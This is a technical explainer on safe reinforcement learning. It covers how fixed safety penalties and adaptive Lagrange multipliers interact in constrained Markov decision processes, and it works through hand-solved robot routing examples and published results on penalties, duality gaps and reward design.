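# Adding safety penalties to the task cost in reinforcement learning, and what this does to Lagrangian methods

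## Task costs, safety costs and the multiplier between them

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns to make a sequence of decisions by trial and error. After each decision, the agent receives a number that scores how the task is going, and training shifts its behaviour towards decisions with better scores. Safe reinforcement learning also considers safety. For example, a delivery robot should reach the door quickly without running into people on the way. A designer can score safety with a second number at every step, then add the two numbers and train on the sum. The designer can also keep the numbers separate, set a limit on the safety number, and enforce it with an adjustable weight called the Lagrange multiplier. Some systems combine these methods, so that a fixed penalty and a changing multiplier discourage the same behaviour.

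### Terms, and two meanings of "cost"

A state describes the agent's situation at one step, such as a robot's position and speed, and an action is what the agent does in that state. A policy is the rule for choosing actions, usually by giving each one a probability. The reward is a number the agent receives after an action, with higher being better, and the task cost is the negative of the reward. Discounting multiplies a reward or cost t steps in the future by γᵗ, where γ is slightly below 1, so that later ones count for less. A critic is a learned estimate, typically a neural network, of the average discounted total still to come from a given state. An action's advantage is the total that follows it minus the critic's prediction for that state. Policy-gradient training runs the current policy, estimates advantages from the results, and adjusts the policy to make better-than-average actions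 more likely. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017) introduced proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a policy-gradient method that clips the ratio of new to old action probabilities, which removes the incentive for very large changes in one update.

The word "cost" has two meanings in this literature. Planning research tends to minimise a cost where reinforcement learning maximises a reward, as *Relating Reinforcement Learning to Dynamic Programming-Based Planning* (Georgiev, Timperi and colleagues, 2026) points out. These differ only in sign, since negating the reward and swapping "max" for "min" gives the same solution, according to the draft textbook *Modern Adaptive Control and Reinforcement Learning*. In papers on safe reinforcement learning, however, "cost" usually means a separate measure of safety problems. *Lyapunov-based Safe Policy Optimization for Continuous Control*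 (Chow, Nachum and colleagues, 2019) uses both senses, calling them "task costs" and "constraint costs", and writes c for the task cost and d for the safety cost. Many other papers use c for the safety cost and d for the limit on it. Here, ℓ is the task cost, c is the constraint cost (the per-step number that counts against a safety limit) and d is the limit.

### The constrained problem

The standard model of sequential decisions is the Markov decision process: states, actions, a reward, and probabilities for the next state that depend only on the current state and action. A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) adds one or more constraint costs, each with a budget. With a single constraint, the problem is to find the policy that

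minimises E[Σℓ] subject to E[Σc] ≤ d,

where Σ adds up an episode, with or without discounting, and E averages over the randomness in the policy and the environment. Apart from the sign of the objective, this is the formulation in *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (2026) and in most of the field.

*Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, by Ray, Achiam and Amodei, introduces Safety Gym, in which simulated robots move through cluttered spaces towards goals, press buttons or push boxes. By default, the safety cost c is 1 at each step where the robot does something unsafe, such as entering a hazardous area, and 0 otherwise. Episodes last 1,000 steps and the experiments set the budget d to 25, so an acceptable policy may do something unsafe on at most 25 steps per episode on average, or 2.5% of the time.

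Ray and colleagues object to putting a safety penalty in the reward because a designer cannot tell before training which penalty weight will give a required level of safety. If the weight is too small, the agent learns unsafe behaviour, and if it is too large, the agent may learn nothing at all. A budget for the safety cost is at least in units that a designer can reason about. Somebody still has to specify the cost c, however, and a badly chosen c makes an agent unsafe just as a badly chosen reward does. Ray and colleagues respond that researchers can learn constraint costs from human data, as they already do with rewards. They also conjecture that a separate cost transfers better between tasks, since a rule against hitting people applies whatever the robot is there to do. This seems plausible and is a reason to separate the two signals, but it does not guarantee that the safety signal is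 right.

### The Lagrangian and one round of training

The Lagrangian method turns the constrained problem into one with a single weighted sum. In shorthand the sum is

ℓ + λ(c − d),

with ℓ and c now standing for expected episode totals and λ ≥ 0 for the multiplier. The policy tries to make this expression small while the multiplier tries to make it large. Suppose the policy exceeds the budget. The bracket is then positive, and a large enough λ makes the sum as bad as one likes. If the policy stays within the budget, the bracket is zero or negative, the multiplier can do no better than λ = 0, and only the task cost remains. So the policy that does best against the worst possible multiplier is exactly the policy that solves the constrained problem.

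Since d does not depend on the policy, the agent can train on the per-step cost ℓ + λc with any ordinary reinforcement learning method while λ is updated alongside. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Representations* (2026) describes this scheme in reward form and cites a proof that it converges to the optimal policy given infinite data. Practical training uses finite data and approximate critics.

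One round goes like this. The agent runs its current policy for a batch of episodes and records ℓ and c separately at each step. In the usual arrangement one critic learns to predict future task cost and another learns to predict future constraint cost, and each yields its own advantage. The training code adds the two advantages, with λ as the weight on the safety one, and shifts the policy towards actions for which the weighted sum is low. It then compares the batch's average episode cost with the budget and updates the multiplier:

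new λ = max(0, λ + η × (average cost − d)).

Here η is a small step size. The multiplier goes up when the policy overspends and down when it underspends, and the "max" stops it at zero, because a negative λ would pay the agent for being unsafe. *SafeDiSTL* (2026) gives the same rule for teams of agents and cautions that it is an idealised template: working algorithms rely on sampled estimates and may alter the objective or the update schedule. (MAPPO-Lagrangian, a multi-agent version of PPO, has the same two separate streams of advantages.)

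Suppose d = 25, λ = 0.5 and η = 0.02, and a batch averages 40 unsafe steps per episode. This exceeds d by 15, so λ rises by 0.3 to 0.8, and in the next round each unsafe step adds 0.8 to the agent's cost instead of 0.5. A later batch that averages 20 would lower λ by 0.1, to 0.7. If λ had been only 0.05 before that batch, the sum would be −0.05, so the rule would set λ to zero, and the agent would train on the task cost alone until a batch again averaged more than 25 unsafe steps per episode.

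The textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (Bista, 2026) describes the multiplier as a learned weight on constraint violation and gives the example of a drone that serves a communication network. The task is measured in reward, so a higher task advantage is better, and the safety cost is excessive delay. Flying to a crowded spot at high power has a task advantage of 5.2 and a safety-cost advantage of 1.4, while hovering has 2.8 and 0.2. Flying is better on the task alone. With a multiplier of 4, flying is worth 5.2 − 4 × 1.4 = −0.4 and hovering is worth 2.8 − 4 × 0.2 = 2.0, so hovering is better.

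The multiplier λ takes time to reach a suitable value, and it can overshoot. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, observe that the basic update behaves like integral control in engineering, because λ accumulates past errors. If three successive batches average 40, 32 and 27 unsafe steps, the policy is improving, yet λ in the example above climbs from 0.5 to 0.8, 0.94 and then 0.98, because each batch is still over budget. By the time the cost reaches 25, λ may be higher than necessary, so the policy becomes too cautious, λ falls, and violations return. Chow and colleagues also object that even if the method ends at a safe policy, λ may produce unsafe ones during training, which matters a good deal on a real robot.

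### Composite costs, and where a safety signal can enter

The alternative to a budget is to charge for safety inside the objective. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Continuous-time Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Epigraph Form*, write this as a composite cost,

ψ = ℓ + κ,

where κ ≥ 0 is a constraint penalty that applies when something unsafe happens. Often κ is just the constraint cost times a fixed penalty weight, κ = βc, but it need not be. A designer might fine the agent for collisions and budget its time near a wall. The term λc looks much like κ and, inside one policy update, does the same work. What separates them is that κ stays where the designer put it, while λ moves until the budget is met, and so a penalty already in the objective will generally change how far the multiplier has to go.

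A safety signal can therefore be part of the training objective, as κ is, or part of the constraint, where c counts against d and affects the policy only through λ. It can also be part of the score researchers use to compare finished methods. They may score an agent on ψ even if it trained on ℓ alone. They may also train a method with a heavy penalty but report its task reward without the penalty and count violations separately.

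The choice of score can change which method looks better, even when the policies stay the same. Suppose policy A finishes an episode with a task cost of 100 and three collisions, and policy B finishes with a task cost of 120 and none. With a penalty of 10 per collision, A totals 130 and B is better at 120. With a penalty of 5, A totals 115 and is better than B.

Wang and colleagues use the negative of the summed ψ as their performance score. They also report a violation rate, which is the share of evaluation episodes (100 by default) in which κ was positive at least once. A collision thus counts in both figures. Ray and colleagues keep the return free of safety terms and report it with the average episode cost and the cost rate, which is the total constraint cost over training divided by the number of steps. They rank any agent that exceeds its cost budget below every agent that stays within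 it, whatever their returns. Across 18 environments, PPO with a multiplier achieved 24% of the return of unconstrained PPO, and its average cost overrun was 2.6% of PPO's. A single summed score would have merged these two results into one number that depended on the penalty weight. The cost rate also shows how much harm the agent did while learning, which the finished policy cannot show. *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning* (2024) notes that many benchmark comparisons look only at the final policy's return and cost.

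### Sparse and dense safety signals

A sparse cost is zero except when a violation occurs. A dense cost also varies before a violation, for example with the distance to an obstacle. Wang and colleagues define one of each for the same simulated world of moving discs. Their sparse cost is 10 when an agent overlaps an obstacle and 0 otherwise. They record the dense cost but leave it out of the task reward. It depends on the depth of overlap δ, which is the sum of the two radii minus the distance between centres. For a single obstacle, the dense cost is 10δ when the discs overlap and 0.25δ when they do not.

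When an agent drifting towards an obstacle has a gap of 0.2 between its edge and the obstacle's, the sparse cost is 0 and the dense cost is −0.05. At a gap of 0.02, the sparse cost is still 0, but the dense cost has risen to −0.005. Once the two discs overlap by 0.05, the sparse cost is 10 and the dense cost is 0.5. Because the dense cost rises throughout the approach, an agent can learn from a near miss. The sparse cost is 0 whether the agent narrowly misses the obstacle or stays far away, so the agent has to hit obstacles to learn where they are, or at least needs a critic that has learned from earlier hits.

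Sparse costs do have the advantage that their totals are easy to interpret. If the cost is 0 or 1 at each step, a budget of 25 allows 25 unsafe steps. With a distance-based cost, the meaning of the same budget depends on the formula, and an agent could use it up without touching anything. The meaning of a 0-or-1 cost still depends on what it counts as a violation. In the Half Cheetah tasks of Wang and colleagues, where a simulated running robot has to avoid walls, the cost becomes 1 when the robot comes within 9 units of a wall, well before contact.

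### A budget on average is not a rule for every step

The CMDP budget d limits the expected cost per episode. With d = 25, a policy that takes 50 unsafe steps in half its episodes and none in the rest satisfies the constraint exactly. That may be acceptable if the cost measures motor wear, but it plainly isn't if the cost measures collisions with people.

*A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, by Wachi, Shen and Sui, describes seven common ways to state a safety constraint. Some cap the total cost of every episode with probability 1, and others require c to stay below a threshold at each step. A joint chance constraint limits the probability of entering an unsafe state during an episode. That probability cannot exceed the expected number of unsafe steps. If the cost is 1 for each unsafe step and 0 otherwise, a budget of 0.05 therefore guarantees that at most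 one episode in twenty contains a violation, but a budget of 25 does not limit that fraction.

The expected budget is popular largely because it is easy to combine with the task cost. If the task and the constraint use the same discount factor, the expected total of ℓ + λc equals the expected total of ℓ plus λ times the expected total of c, so an ordinary learning algorithm can handle the weighted sum one step at a time. The probability of ever entering an unsafe state does not split up over steps in the same way. Bista therefore recommends Lagrangian methods for cumulative or average limits and, for collisions, a separate filter that corrects unsafe actions before the robot carries them out.

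Papers do not always distinguish the two kinds of constraint. Wang and colleagues formally require c ≤ 0 at every future moment, where c is a signed function of the state, yet two of the methods they compare against are Lagrangian methods, which were built for expected budgets. The two constraints coincide when c is never negative and d = 0, because the average of c can then be zero only if the agent has no violations, leaving aside events of probability zero.

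## A two-route problem solved by hand

A delivery robot can reach a door by two routes. The long route has a task cost of 10 and avoids people. The short route has a task cost of 6 but runs through a crowd, where the robot bumps into someone once per trip. The policy is a number p, the probability of taking the short route, and the budget d allows an average of 0.25 contacts per trip. The example and its algebra are original to this report, and published results are cited by name.

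An average trip has a task cost of 10 − 4p and involves p contacts. Raising p lowers the task cost, so the best policy uses the whole budget, with p = 0.25 and an average task cost of 9. A budget of 0.35 would lower the average task cost to 8.6, a reduction of 0.4 for 0.1 extra contacts, so the Lagrange multiplier λ* is 4. The best policy has to randomise, because a robot that always took the same route could only stay within the budget by taking the long one, with a task cost of 10 on every trip.

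### Fixed weights and alternating routes

Suppose the designer drops the budget and simply charges w for each contact. An average trip then costs

10 − 4p + wp = 10 + (w − 4)p,

which is a straight line in p. With any w below 4 the line slopes down, and the agent always takes the short route, at four times the allowed contacts. With any w above 4 it never does. At exactly 4 the line is flat and every p costs 10, so the right policy ties with all the wrong ones. A designer who somehow knew λ* and used it as the fixed weight would gain nothing by it.

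The blog post *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020) explains this by noting that a decision problem with a single reward always has an optimal policy that does not randomise. If the constrained problem can only be solved by randomising, then at the right penalty weight some non-random policy must tie with the solution, even though it does not solve the constrained problem. The post compares this to playing rock-paper-scissors against an opponent who plays all three moves equally often. Every strategy then earns the same on average, but only the even mixture cannot be exploited once the opponent can adapt.

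A multiplier that adapts during training does better, but only on average across rounds. Suppose the usual update has a step size of 0.8, λ starts at 3.9, and the agent finds the route with the lowest total cost in every round. At 3.9 that is the short route, so the batch averages one contact per trip, 0.75 over budget, and λ rises by 0.6 to 4.5. The long route then has the lower total cost. Each batch without contacts is 0.25 under budget and lowers λ by 0.2, to 4.3, 4.1 and then 3.9, where the cycle starts again. One round in four uses the short route, so contacts average 0.25 and the task cost averages 9. But no single round has the right policy, so anyone who stops training and keeps the latest policy gets a robot that either always goes through the crowd or never does.

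### A penalty in the objective as well as a budget

Now the designer keeps the budget and also adds βc to the objective, so that the agent trains on ℓ + βc + λ(c − d). The choice of route depends only on the total charge per contact, β + λ. When that total is above 4 the robot makes no contacts and λ falls, and when it is below 4 the robot makes too many and λ rises. So λ hovers around 4 − β, unless that would be negative, in which case it stops at zero. The multiplier at the optimum is therefore

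max(0, λ* − β).

With β = 1 the multiplier is 3 and the best policy is still p = 0.25. The penalty and the multiplier add up to 4, the weight on contacts at which the two routes score equally. With β = 10 the penalty alone exceeds that weight, so the multiplier goes to zero and the robot never takes the short route. The task cost is then 10 and the whole contact budget is unused. This policy is optimal for the composite cost, on which p = 0 scores 10 and p = 0.25 scores 9 + 2.5 = 11.5. It is worse only on task cost alone, where it scores 10 and p = 0.25 scores 9.

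A penalty below λ* does not change the optimal policy. Any two policies with the same number of contacts incur the same βc, so ℓ alone still ranks the policies that use the full budget. At β = 4 exactly, there is again a tie, though a milder one. The multiplier is zero and every p from 0 to 0.25 is optimal on the composite cost, even though the task cost falls from 10 to 9 over that range.

The penalty also changes what it means when the multiplier λ settles at zero during training. Without a penalty, this means that the best policy for the task already meets the safety limit, whereas with β = 10 it means that the penalty is larger than needed to meet the limit. A designer can tell which case applies by removing the penalty and checking whether λ stays at zero.

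### A task cost that curves

The jump at 4 comes from the straight line. Suppose instead that the robot has one route and chooses a speed x between 0 and 1, with task cost ℓ = 8(1 − x)² and x expected contacts. The budget is still 0.25. Going faster always lowers the task cost, so the best speed is the highest the budget allows, x = 0.25, with a task cost of 8 × 0.75² = 4.5. The slope of the task cost at that point is −16 × 0.75 = −12, so λ* = 12.

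Here a fixed weight can work. With a penalty of w per contact, the best speed is x = 1 − w/16 as long as w is at most 16, so a weight of 12 makes 0.25 the only best speed. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025) state more generally in *Position* that, for convex problems (those whose costs curve upwards or run straight), the constrained solution minimises the weighted sum when the weight equals the Lagrange multiplier, and that it is the only minimiser if the task cost is strictly convex.

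The designer has to know that the right weight is 12. A weight of 11 gives x = 0.3125, which is 25% over budget, and a weight of 13 gives 0.1875. Ray and colleagues raised this difficulty, and Ramirez and colleagues add an argument about accountability. Lowering the weight from 12 to 11 relaxes the requirement as much as raising a stated limit from 0.25 to 0.3125, but the change is less visible and can be mistaken for routine tuning. Ramirez and colleagues don't make this objection where safety really is one preference among several.

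The shift in the multiplier works as before, but the penalty can be larger before it changes anything:

| β | Two routes: multiplier | p | Task cost | Speed: multiplier | x | Task cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 0.25 | 9 | 12 | 0.25 | 4.5 |
| 1 | 3 | 0.25 | 9 | 11 | 0.25 | 4.5 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 2 | 0.25 | 4.5 |
| 14 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0.125 | 6.125 |
| 20 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 8 |

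Whether β is too large depends on λ*. A penalty of β = 10 is harmless in the speed problem but leaves the whole budget unused in the two-route problem. With two routes, the robot stops taking the short one as soon as β passes 4, while in the speed problem its speed falls gradually as β rises above 12.

### Penalties that do not track the constraint cost

So far κ has been a multiple of c. Suppose instead that the budget still limits contacts with people, but the penalty is for driving close to walls. The long route passes more walls, so κ is 3 on the long route and 1 on the short one. The composite costs are then 13 and 7, and the average per trip is 13 − 6p. The best policy within the budget is still p = 0.25, with a task cost of 9, but the multiplier is now 6. The safety penalty has made the unsafe route relatively more attractive, and the multiplier has to rise to offset this. In general,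 the multiplier in this problem is 4 minus the extra penalty on the short route (its κ minus the long route's), or zero if the result is negative. Here the extra penalty is 1 − 3 = −2.

With only two routes, a binding budget leaves only one policy, so changing κ can change the multiplier but not the behaviour. With a third route, κ can change the behaviour too. Suppose the third route has a task cost of 9.5, 0.25 contacts and no wall penalty. Mixing the other two routes produces the same number of contacts at a task cost of 9, so the robot should ignore the third route if only task cost matters. But the composite cost is 11.5 for the mixture and 9.5 for the third route, so the robot takes the third route every time. It uses the budget exactly, yet its task cost is 0.5 higher than necessary, so using the full budget doesn't prove that the penalty was harmless.

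### A budget of zero

When d = 0 in the two-route problem, only p = 0 is acceptable, and any weight above 4 makes it the single best choice. A finite weight at which the penalised problem has the same solutions as the constrained one is called an exact penalty in optimisation. In theory, a weight of 5,000 works as well here as a weight of 5.

*Safe Value Functions* (Massiani, Heim and colleagues, 2021) proves a version of this for sequential problems with deterministic dynamics, where the constraint is that the system never enters a set of failure states. If the penalty on failure is above some finite threshold, every optimal controller for the penalized task is safe from any state where safety is still possible, and is also optimal for the original constrained task. The proof assumes an upper limit on the delay between failure becoming unavoidable and failure occurring. Discounting shrinks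 the penalty over that delay, so the threshold grows exponentially with the delay.

One example is a robot on a shelf with a badly designed reward of −1 per unit of time on most of the shelf and +1 while falling off it. With the default settings, the formula gives a threshold of about 4.4 when the fall lasts one unit of time and about 39 when it lasts three. The penalty needed also depends on the task reward. In a satellite example, any positive penalty is enough if the only reward is for reaching the target orbit. If the designers also reward being near the right altitude at any speed, the satellite can collect reward when a crash is already inevitable, so the penalty has to be 111.

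The same paper shows that the result fails when the designer allows some risk. In a two-state example with a permitted failure probability of 0.1, the only penalty compatible with the solution is 10, and at that penalty every probability from 0 to 1 scores the same, as in the two-route problem. Zero risk is easier because the designer can translate it into a rule about which states to avoid, leaving an ordinary problem with no budget in the remaining states.

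A finite weight can fail to enforce a budget of zero. Suppose the task cost is ℓ = 10 − 4√p, where p is again the expected number of contacts. Going from no contacts to one in ten thousand trips lowers the task cost by 0.04, or 400 per contact, and this reduction per contact grows without limit as p approaches zero. With a penalty of w per contact, the best policy has p = 4/w², provided w is at least 2. Contacts therefore occur on 4% of trips with a weight of 10 and on 0.04% with a weight of 100, and no finite weight eliminates them. A multiplier updated to enforce d = 0 would keep rising forever. With finitely many states and actions, the constrained problem is a linear program, so the lowest task cost is a piecewise linear function of the budget, with finitely many pieces and a finite slope at zero. A large enough finite weight therefore enforces a zero budget in that setting, but may not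 for robots with continuous controls.

Many learning algorithms also give the agent a bonus for randomness, measured by the entropy of its action probabilities, to keep it exploring. In the two-route problem, a bonus equal to the entropy makes the best policy p = 1/(1 + e^(w − 4)). Now p falls smoothly as w increases instead of jumping, so a fixed weight of about 5.1 gives p = 0.25. However, p never reaches zero, and at w = 10 the robot still takes the short route on about one trip in 400. *Viability of Future Actions* (2025) proves more generally that, for any positive level of risk the designer will tolerate, some finite penalty brings the risk of the entropy-regularised policy below that level.

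### Charging only for the excess

An exact penalty is also possible with a positive budget if the charge applies only to contacts above the budget. In the two-route problem the objective becomes

10 − 4p + w × max(0, p − 0.25).

Below p = 0.25, raising p lowers the penalized cost. Above 0.25, raising p increases it for any w greater than 4, so a weight of 5 gives exactly the right policy. Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2022) use this kind of penalty in P3O, a variant of PPO they introduce in *Penalized Proximal Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning*. Their theorem is that each policy update with such a penalty has the same solutions as the constrained update if the weight is at least as large as the largest multiplier. In the two-route problem, the weight must be strictly larger than the multiplier, because at w = 4 every p from 0.25 to 1 has the same penalized cost.

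Squaring the excess removes the corner in the max function, and the solution becomes p = 0.25 + 2/w, which is 0.45 at a weight of 10 and 0.27 at a weight of 100. *CSPO* (2026) notes that smooth penalties typically need an infinite weight to be exact, and that finite weights suffice only for certain non-smooth penalties. Very large weights are unattractive in practice. In P3O, for example, the bound on the error from using data gathered with the old policy grows in proportion to the weight.

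This kind of penalty depends on the average over many trips, and a designer cannot calculate it from a single step, so it is not a composite cost in the sense of ψ = ℓ + κ. In *Reward Penalties on Augmented States for Solving Richly Constrained RL Effectively*, Jiang, Mai and colleagues add the cost incurred so far to the state and penalise only the trips whose total cost exceeds the budget. Their small example has three paths, two with reward 8 and cost 5 and one with reward 3 and cost 3. The budget is 4, and each path must keep a probability of at least 0.1. Raising the weight in steps, they first get a safe policy at 1.1, compared with 2.6 when the weight applies to all cost.

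A lower weight is useful, but the policy is the same in both cases and is not the best one. It takes the two high-cost paths as rarely as the rules allow and earns 4 on average. Taking them half the time would use exactly the budget of 4 and earn 5.5. Jiang and colleagues guarantee that a large enough weight gives a policy within the expected budget, but not that the policy is optimal. Their technique would make no difference in the two-route problem, because any trip through the crowd exceeds 0.25 by itself.

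### Zero duality gap, and why it does not supply the policy

For any fixed λ, the minimum of ℓ + λ(c − d) over all policies is a lower bound on the constrained optimum, because the added term is never positive for a policy within budget. In the two-route problem with d = 0.25, this bound is 6 + 0.75λ up to λ = 4 and 10 − 0.25λ after that. It peaks at λ = 4 with a value of 9, which equals the constrained optimum. The duality gap is the difference between the constrained optimum and the highest such bound, so here it is zero.

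Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019), in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap*, prove that the gap is zero for CMDPs in general, given bounded rewards and a policy that strictly satisfies the constraints (Slater's condition). Expected costs are not convex functions of the policy, so the proof instead describes each policy by its occupation measure, the discounted share of time it spends on each combination of state and action. Expected costs are linear in these shares. For any weighted average of two policies' shares, there is a policy with exactly those shares, and its costs are the same weighted average of the two policies' costs. The best achievable task cost is therefore a convex function of the budget, and a standard theorem then gives a zero gap.

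A counterexample from Ramirez and colleagues helps to show why randomisation matters here. They minimise cos x subject to sin x ≤ ε, for x between 0 and π/2. With ε = 0.6, the best x gives a cost of 0.8 and a multiplier of 0.75. But every weight below 1 leads to x = π/2, which breaks the limit, and every weight above 1 leads to x = 0, which is needlessly cautious. The best lower bound is only 0.4, so the gap is 0.4. CMDPs allow random choices. If this problem did too, picking π/2 with probability 0.6 and 0 otherwise would meet the limit on average at a cost of 0.4, which would close the gap.

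The lower bound also shows that the best multiplier shifts to max(0, λ* − β) in any CMDP where λ* exists, not only in the two-route problem. If D(λ) is the bound, adding βc to the objective changes it to D(β + λ) + βd, because the policy faces the total weight β + λ and βd is constant. D is the minimum of a family of straight lines, so it rises to its peak at λ* and then falls. The best λ therefore makes β + λ equal to λ*, or is zero if β is already larger than λ*.

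Slater's condition fails at zero budget when costs are non-negative, since no policy can have fewer than zero contacts, and λ* may then not exist. With a task cost of 10 − 4√p, for example, the bound is 10 − 4/λ for λ of at least 2. The bound approaches the true optimum of 10 as λ grows, so the gap is zero, but no finite λ reaches it. The theorem also assumes fixed transition probabilities, and the gap can be positive if the guarantee must hold over a range of them. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) gives a small example.

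Paternain and colleagues extend the result to neural networks, with a gap that shrinks in proportion to the network's error in representing an arbitrary policy. They test it on a grid with two bridges, where the shorter path to the goal crosses an unsafe bridge that the agent must avoid with 99% probability. When they solve for the best path exactly at each value of the multiplier, the gap effectively vanishes. When they take a single policy-gradient step per update, the gap shrinks more slowly, but the agent still learns to use the safe bridge.

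A zero gap means that the best weighted problem has the right value, but solving that problem may not produce the right policy. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) proves this. In its example, an agent moves between a base and two sites. From the base it must go to one of the sites, and from a site it can stay or return to base. It has to spend at least a third of its time at each site and as much of the rest as possible at the base. Choosing between the two available moves with a fair coin solves the problem.

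No fixed weighting singles out a solution. Suppose the base has a weight of 1 and the sites have weights λ₁ and λ₂. If both λ₁ and λ₂ are below 1, the best policy keeps the agent at the base half the time, which leaves too little time for the two sites together. If the larger one is above 1, the agent should stay at that site permanently. If both equal 1, all policies score the same.

Multiplier updates behave here as they do in the two-route problem. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues show that the sequence of actions taken during the updates meets the constraints in the long run with probability one, and that its average reward differs from the optimum by at most an amount proportional to the step size. They do not prove convergence to an optimal policy, and the two-route example shows why this cannot be guaranteed in general. Ordinary training adds a delay because it improves the policy a little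 at a time. In one of their runs, the multiplier for a site passed its threshold after about 382,000 short episodes, but the policy switched only after about 390,000, because the agent had to relearn the other behaviour each time.

Their remedy, state augmentation, makes the multiplier λ part of the state. During training the agent practises with many values of λ and learns the best response to each. λ keeps updating after training, while the agent works. In the two-route problem the learned policy would be "short route if λ is below 4, otherwise long", and λ would track how many contacts the robot has made relative to its allowance. In a larger test, the agent had to monitor four regions for at least 20%, 15%, 10% and 5% of the time, and all 100 runs met all four requirements. Averaging the policies from many rounds would also work, but the designer would have to store every network, because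 averaging the parameters of neural networks does not average their behaviour.

Yu, Bae and Lee (2026), in *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation*, add the accumulated violation to the state and keep the reward function fixed. This function subtracts the change in a potential Φ from each step's reward. Φ is zero while the agent is within its budget, then grows quadratically, then linearly with slope Λ. The intermediate values of Φ cancel over a whole run, so the total reward is reduced only by Φ of the final violation. With Λ = 8 and a quadratic part 2 contacts wide, the best plan for 1,000 trips in the two-route problem takes the short route 251 times, one more than the budget allows. Yu and colleagues use this construction to prove that both total violation and total lost reward grow roughly with the square root of the number of steps. Their method is the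 first computationally efficient one with that guarantee for their general class of continuing problems with finitely many states. The guarantees for earlier efficient methods grew with the two-thirds power of the number of steps.

All of these remedies involve randomising or alternating between routes, which a designer may not want. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* raises the problem of explaining to a customer that a dice roll decided what happened. It also shows that the best policy without randomness can be far worse than the best randomised one, and that even checking whether any policy without randomness meets the constraints is NP-hard, which means that no efficient general method is known. The objection seems even stronger for a robot in a crowd, and it is an objection to having a positive budget for contacts.

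### The exchange rate in a weight

A fixed weight also sets how much harm the designer will accept for a given amount of progress. With w = 3, the two-route robot causes a contact whenever that saves more than 3 units of task cost. Under a budget, this rate is calculated from the limit, and a limit of 0.25 contacts gives a rate of 4 units of task cost per contact. If the objective also contains a penalty, the agent trades contacts for task cost at a rate of β plus the multiplier.

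Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, turn this into a test of published reward functions. They compare the total reward G of three drives: one that reaches its destination, one that crashes halfway, and one in which the car stays parked. They then find the probability q of success at which the reward function is indifferent between driving and staying parked:

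G(parked) = q × G(success) + (1 − q) × G(crash).

Rearranging shows that the odds q/(1 − q) equal the loss from crashing divided by the gain from arriving, both measured relative to staying parked. These odds are the number of successful trips per crash. Adding half a trip for the distance driven before the crash and multiplying by the length of the route gives kilometres per collision. For a 1 km route with reward 10 for arriving, 0 for staying parked and −90 for crashing, the odds are 9. Driving therefore has a higher expected reward than staying parked for any driver who covers more than 9.5 km per collision. Raising this threshold to 100,000 km would take a crash reward of about −1,000,000.

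Knox and colleagues could apply the test to nine reward functions from research on autonomous driving. Seven of them gave the drive that crashes halfway a higher score than leaving the car parked. Even the strictest of the nine would allow a driver to crash 2,000 times as often as the estimate for a legally drunk American aged 16 or 17. That estimate is rough, and one of the nine papers presented its task as a racing game, to which real-world standards do not apply.

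Weak collision penalties serve a practical purpose. With a realistic penalty, an agent that drives badly at the start of training may correctly learn that it should not move at all, and then it never improves. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a better policy, or with a small collision weight that rises to its true value during training. The eight research teams that described their design process to Knox and colleagues had all tuned the reward by trial and error until the agent behaved acceptably.

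## Fixed weights against adjusted multipliers

Adjusting the multiplier automatically should make such trial and error unnecessary. In convex problems, a fixed weight of λ* gives the same result, but only if the agent fully solves the weighted problem, which a neural network halfway through training has not done. Experiments are needed to determine whether an adjusted multiplier leads to a policy as good as the one from the best fixed weight.

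### Training on reward minus weighted cost

*Reward Constrained Policy Optimization* (Tessler, Mankowitz and Mannor, 2018) reports an early comparison of fixed weights and adjusted multipliers on simulated robots. Its method, RCPO, trains an ordinary algorithm with r − λc as the reward at every step, where r is the task reward and c is the constraint cost. This is the weighted sum ℓ + λc with its sign reversed. A single critic learns to predict the future total of r − λc, instead of separate critics for the task and the constraint cost.

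RCPO updates λ from the constraint as measured over whole episodes, and uses the per-step c only to guide the policy. The constraint therefore need not be a discounted sum. It can be the average torque in the motors or the probability of a crash, which a critic cannot learn step by step in the usual way. Tessler and colleagues prove that RCPO converges to a policy within the limit, though not necessarily the best one, if every local minimum of the discounted penalty is also within the limit. The proof requires the critic to learn fastest, the policy more slowly and λ slowest of all, so that λ is nearly constant while the policy learns. In their robot experiments, λ does have by far the smallest learning rate, 5 × 10⁻⁷, but the critic's rate is half the policy's, whereas the proof requires it to be higher.

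*Adaptive Reward Penalty in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, an ICLR Blogposts article, reproduces the method with a small change to PPO's code. At each step, PPO computes an error by adding the reward r to the critic's discounted estimate for the next state and subtracting its estimate for the current state. The reproduction replaces r with r − λc in this calculation, stores c during each episode and updates λ after each batch. On HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot with a torque limit, λ grew too slowly at first, so the reproduction raised λ's learning rate above the policy's. This breaks the proof's assumption that λ has the lower learning rate, but the robot still learned to walk within the limit.

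The useful weights also differed from those in the original experiments. Tessler and colleagues found that HalfCheetah hardly moved with a fixed λ of 0.1, with a reward of −0.4 and a torque of 14%. In the ICLR Blogposts reproduction, a weight ten times larger gave a reward of about 1,500 and a torque of 39%, well over the limit. The suggested explanation is that PPO's clipping slows the policy's response to the penalty, but the original experiments used PPO too. Whatever the cause, a weight that works in one implementation can fail in another, even for the same robot and constraint.

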